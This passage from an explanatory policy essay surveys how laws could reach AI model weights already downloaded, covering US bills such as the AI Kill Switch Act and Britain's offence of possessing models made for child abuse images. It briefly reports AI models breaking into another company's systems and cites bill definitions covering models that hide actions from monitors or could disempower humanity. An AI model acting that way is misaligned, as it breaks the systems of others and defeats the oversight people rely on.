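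Weights seem to have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because no human writes them line by line and nobody can read an argument in several billion numbers. But researchers study and publish weights, and a model's answers can express opinions. American courts don't appear to have settled whether weights are speech. If they followed the reasoning about DVDs, the government could probably restrict a model for its dangerous functions, as long as the rule didn't restrict much more than necessary. A ban on every Chinese model, including small translation models, might fail that test.

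The government's stated reasons for a ban would matter too. The State Department has complained that Chinese models advance Beijing's narratives. If Congress banned the models for that reason, it would be restricting ideas, which courts rarely allow. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

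In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices accepted that Congress could act to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. The same argument could support a ban on DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to China, but not a ban on a model that runs offline.

Procurement rules avoid most of these difficulties because the government has wide freedom to decide what it buys and what its own staff install. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security both suggested publishing evidence about security risks and discouraging government contractors from using Chinese models. A contractor's employee could still run Qwen on a personal laptop at home.

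## Laws aimed at copies already downloaded

Procurement rules and hosting bans don't affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. To affect those copies, a law has to place a duty on the people who hold them or on the machines that run them. Members of Congress proposed several bills on powerful AI in 2026, and nearly all place duties only on companies. Britain's Parliament, however, passed a law making it an offence to possess one narrow kind of AI model.

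### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

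- It operates an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million.
- It offers that system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The bill also exempts anyone who runs or shares a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A private person with a downloaded model therefore has no duties under it.

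After a serious incident, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor or unintentionally causing at least $100 million of damage, the department could order the company to use its switch. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The telemetry would presumably come from the company's own servers, because the bill doesn't require companies to collect any from users' devices.

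The bill is unclear about a company that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights. If the department decided that the duty to shut a model down included downloaded copies, the company could never comply, and the fines could reach:

365 × $2 million = $730 million a year

Most companies would then stop publishing their largest models, so the bill would in effect limit distribution. If the department decided that the duty covered only the company's own service, the bill would not affect downloaded copies. The bill's only guidance on this choice is that the department must consider how developers make weights available when it updates its definitions each year.

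Lieu seems to have had hosted models in mind. In an August interview posted on his website, he urged Congress to pass the bill in 2026 because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed a much broader law in September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

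These definitions depend on what a system can do, not on who runs it or how much it earns, so they could cover a file on a private computer. The phrase about modification matters most for open weights, which anyone can retrain. The definitions are vague enough that it is debatable whether the best models of late 2026 already meet them. If they do, similar open-weight models might follow in less than a year, given how far open models have recently lagged.

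Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing the AI systems it covers. Downloading a prohibited model would count as acquiring it, and sharing it by torrent would count as distributing it. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who broke the law recklessly could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

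It is less clear what would happen to someone who downloaded the model before the ban. Keeping a file may not count as acquiring it, though running it might count as deploying it. The sponsors' summary mentions only development and deployment, so private holders do not seem to be a priority for them.

Sanders and Casar's bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Companies could carry out such an order on their own servers and probably on vendor-controlled models. But disconnecting a laptop from the internet doesn't stop a model that runs offline, and the department would first have to find the laptop. Sanders and Casar want the department to monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life, but they don't propose checks or reporting software on personal devices.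 The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three other proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by then.

The FRONTIER Act is the furthest developed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the kill-switch bill. It would mainly require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios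 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

All these duties fall on companies. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, explains that the longer draft from which the FRONTIER Act came applied its development rules to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The cybersecurity part of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposed only a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software. The draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models, but left states free to regulate what happens after deployment. A state could therefore still have passed a law on how people use downloaded models.

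Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. As Transformer describes it, the bill is the closest of the three to a distribution limit. Like the compulsory safety tests that Amodei supports, it would apply before release, so it would have no obvious effect on weights that people already hold or that developers publish from China.

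The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. If that liability extended to copies running on strangers' computers, publishing weights would become much riskier, but people holding copies would still have no duty to report anything.

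In September, Senate negotiators were working on a similar idea, a draft that would let the government stop the release of certain highly advanced models, subject to a challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Anthropic's own draft bill would allow a judge to halt a model's release or use, but only if there were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

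The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September, involves the most monitoring of the proposals. WLRN reports that the bill would have the government's standards institute write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. A company could apply such guidelines to models on its staff's laptops, but they would not be aimed at people using models at home.

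### Britain's possession offence

Britain's offence applies directly to the person who has the file. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The term includes programs, services and information in electronic form, so a file of weights on a laptop is covered. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create equivalent offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

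According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the law responds to offenders who retrain ordinary image generators on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and who sometimes sell the retrained models. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models that imitated 128 different named victims. British law already prohibited the abuse images but did not cover the models used to make them.

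The act contains several defences:

- The person received the model without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.
- The person didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was.
- The person was preventing or investigating crime, or working for the intelligence agencies or the communications regulator, Ofcom, on certain of their functions.
- An internet company only carried the file, or stored it for a user without knowing what it was and removed it promptly on finding out.

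The defendant has to prove the first three. The act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* explains that the existing ban on the images had prevented developers from checking whether their models could produce them.

The act became law on 29 April 2026, but section 255 lets ministers decide when the model offence starts. A first group of other provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the official copy of 25 August still marked the model offence as not in force. There are no known prosecutions, and none were possible while the offence had no start date. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), however, describes adapting and distributing such models as already illegal. Until the offence starts, police have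 to rely on the images themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026.

### How the police would find a model

Police can enforce a possession offence without monitoring devices or requiring them to report anything, because they can find the model when they search a computer seized for some other reason. Prosecutors can then add a charge or seek a longer sentence.

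There are many other reasons to search a device. Police in England and Wales arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*. In one case of AI-generated abuse images, College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* identifies the offender's chat messages as the most important evidence, because they led investigators to the real children involved. UKNIP's *Kent Man Admits Using AI to Create Child Sex Images* describes a man whose phone had monitoring software that alerted the police. A court had ordered the software for his phone, which is very different from installing it on everyone's.

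The act also lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect it contains child abuse material. A scan of about 15 seconds then checks the device for images already in a police database, so it would miss an AI model. But if the traveller refuses without good reason, officers can seize the device and copy everything on it, and that search could find a model. In trials, 70% of the 44 devices that officers examined with the owner's consent produced useful intelligence. The factsheet doesn't explain how officers chose the travellers, so this figure can't be applied to travellers in general.

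Someone who keeps a model at home, shares nothing and attracts no other suspicion will probably never face a search. The government estimates that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children. Arrests run at about 12,000 a year, so even if every arrest involved a different person from that group, the police would reach:

12,000 ÷ 840,000 = about 1.4% a year

This shows how much the law depends on deterrence and on other investigations, but it isn't a detection rate, because many of the 840,000 may have committed no offence.

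Possession offences can also apply to old copies. On 6 November 2026 Britain brought into force a separate offence from the same act, covering possession of certain violent and incest-themed pornography. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reports the justice ministry's view that possession is a continuing act, so people had to delete files saved before that date. By the same reasoning, a ban on possessing a model would presumably cover people who downloaded it earlier, whom a ban on "acquiring" it may miss.

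The start of the pornography offence also showed that people are nervous about device monitoring. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, worried about false claims that the law would let the authorities monitor the contents of people's phones. The law gives them no such power. One detective said compliance would be hard to check, and the head of her unit wanted officers to focus on distributors.

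### Why the definition has to be narrow

Britain's definition depends on what a model was made or adapted for. An ordinary image generator may be able to produce abuse images with some effort, but its developer built it for other purposes. The government also says the offence isn't meant for AI developers. A definition based on what a model can produce would cover everyone who uses a general image generator at home.

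A file of weights doesn't show its purpose, so prosecutors would need other evidence, such as training images on the same disk, a file name, an advertisement or the results of running the model. Some cases will be hard, such as when someone combines a general model with an add-on trained on adult pornography. Parliament seems to have recognised the risk of going too far. A related offence in the act, *Purported intimate image generators*, deals with tools that make fake intimate pictures of people, and its heading covers making and supplying them but not possessing them.

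A model made for child abuse images has almost no legitimate use outside policing and safety testing, so it is reasonable to make possessing one a crime. Few of the models that worry American officials have so little legitimate use. Both a criminal and a bank's security team might want a Chinese model adapted to find software flaws. The case for a possession offence is even weaker for a general model such as Qwen. If a million people had it and one in 10,000 used it for crime, the offence would cover 100 criminals and 999,900 other people.

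A possession offence is also a weak deterrent against someone planning a very serious crime. A person who intends to use a model to help make a biological weapon already risks a far longer sentence than five years, and the police might not find the model until after the attack. The offence is more useful against people who collect or trade illegal models over a long period, because each sale or message gives investigators another chance to find them.

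The table compares the British offence with the main American proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who must act | Does it cover a private holder? | Checks or reporting on personal devices | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million from a hosted model | No, personal use is exempt | None | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or company | Yes, if they acquire or distribute a banned system | None proposed, though the government could order systems disabled | Not law |
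| FRONTIER Act | Companies that train the most capable models | No | None | Not law; Trahan is revising it |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | No holder duty reported | None reported | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | AI companies | No holder duty reported | None reported | Discussion draft |
| British model offence | Anyone who makes, holds or supplies a banned model | Yes | None | Passed; no start date as of late August |

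The American bills would mostly regulate a few large companies while they still control a model. That could keep dangerous weights from reaching the public, but would do little once the public has them. The British offence covers every copy, wherever it is, but only of models that almost nobody can justify having. A government could adopt both, since a rule for developers doesn't conflict with an offence for holders. Together they would still not cover a general-purpose model that someone has already downloaded and quietly misuses.

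### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

The incoming majority has promised investigations more clearly than any particular AI law. Jeffries has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their powers. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not taken a position on a joint committee. A new cross-party group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to help write AI bills. Its leaders include Moran, who co-sponsored the kill-switch bill, and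 Beyer, who co-wrote the SAFE AI outline.

President Trump is the main obstacle. In September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. His tone has since softened a little. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

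Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans there. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. All current bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

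The FRONTIER Act seems the most likely to advance. It began with sponsors from both parties, and its reporting and audit duties resemble rules that several states already have. But Lau and colleagues note that Trahan was revising it and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add rules for AI systems that help build new AI systems. Losing Obernolte would make it easier to strengthen the bill in the House but harder to find Republican votes in the Senate.

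The kill-switch bill could also advance, perhaps as part of a larger bill, because it is short, has a Republican co-sponsor and responds to an incident that legislators remember. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would probably face a veto even if they passed the Senate. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of the main American proposals that clearly threatens private holders with prison.

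States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and many of their candidates promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance. But legislators who ran against surveillance would find it awkward to require their constituents' laptops to run software that reports how people use AI.
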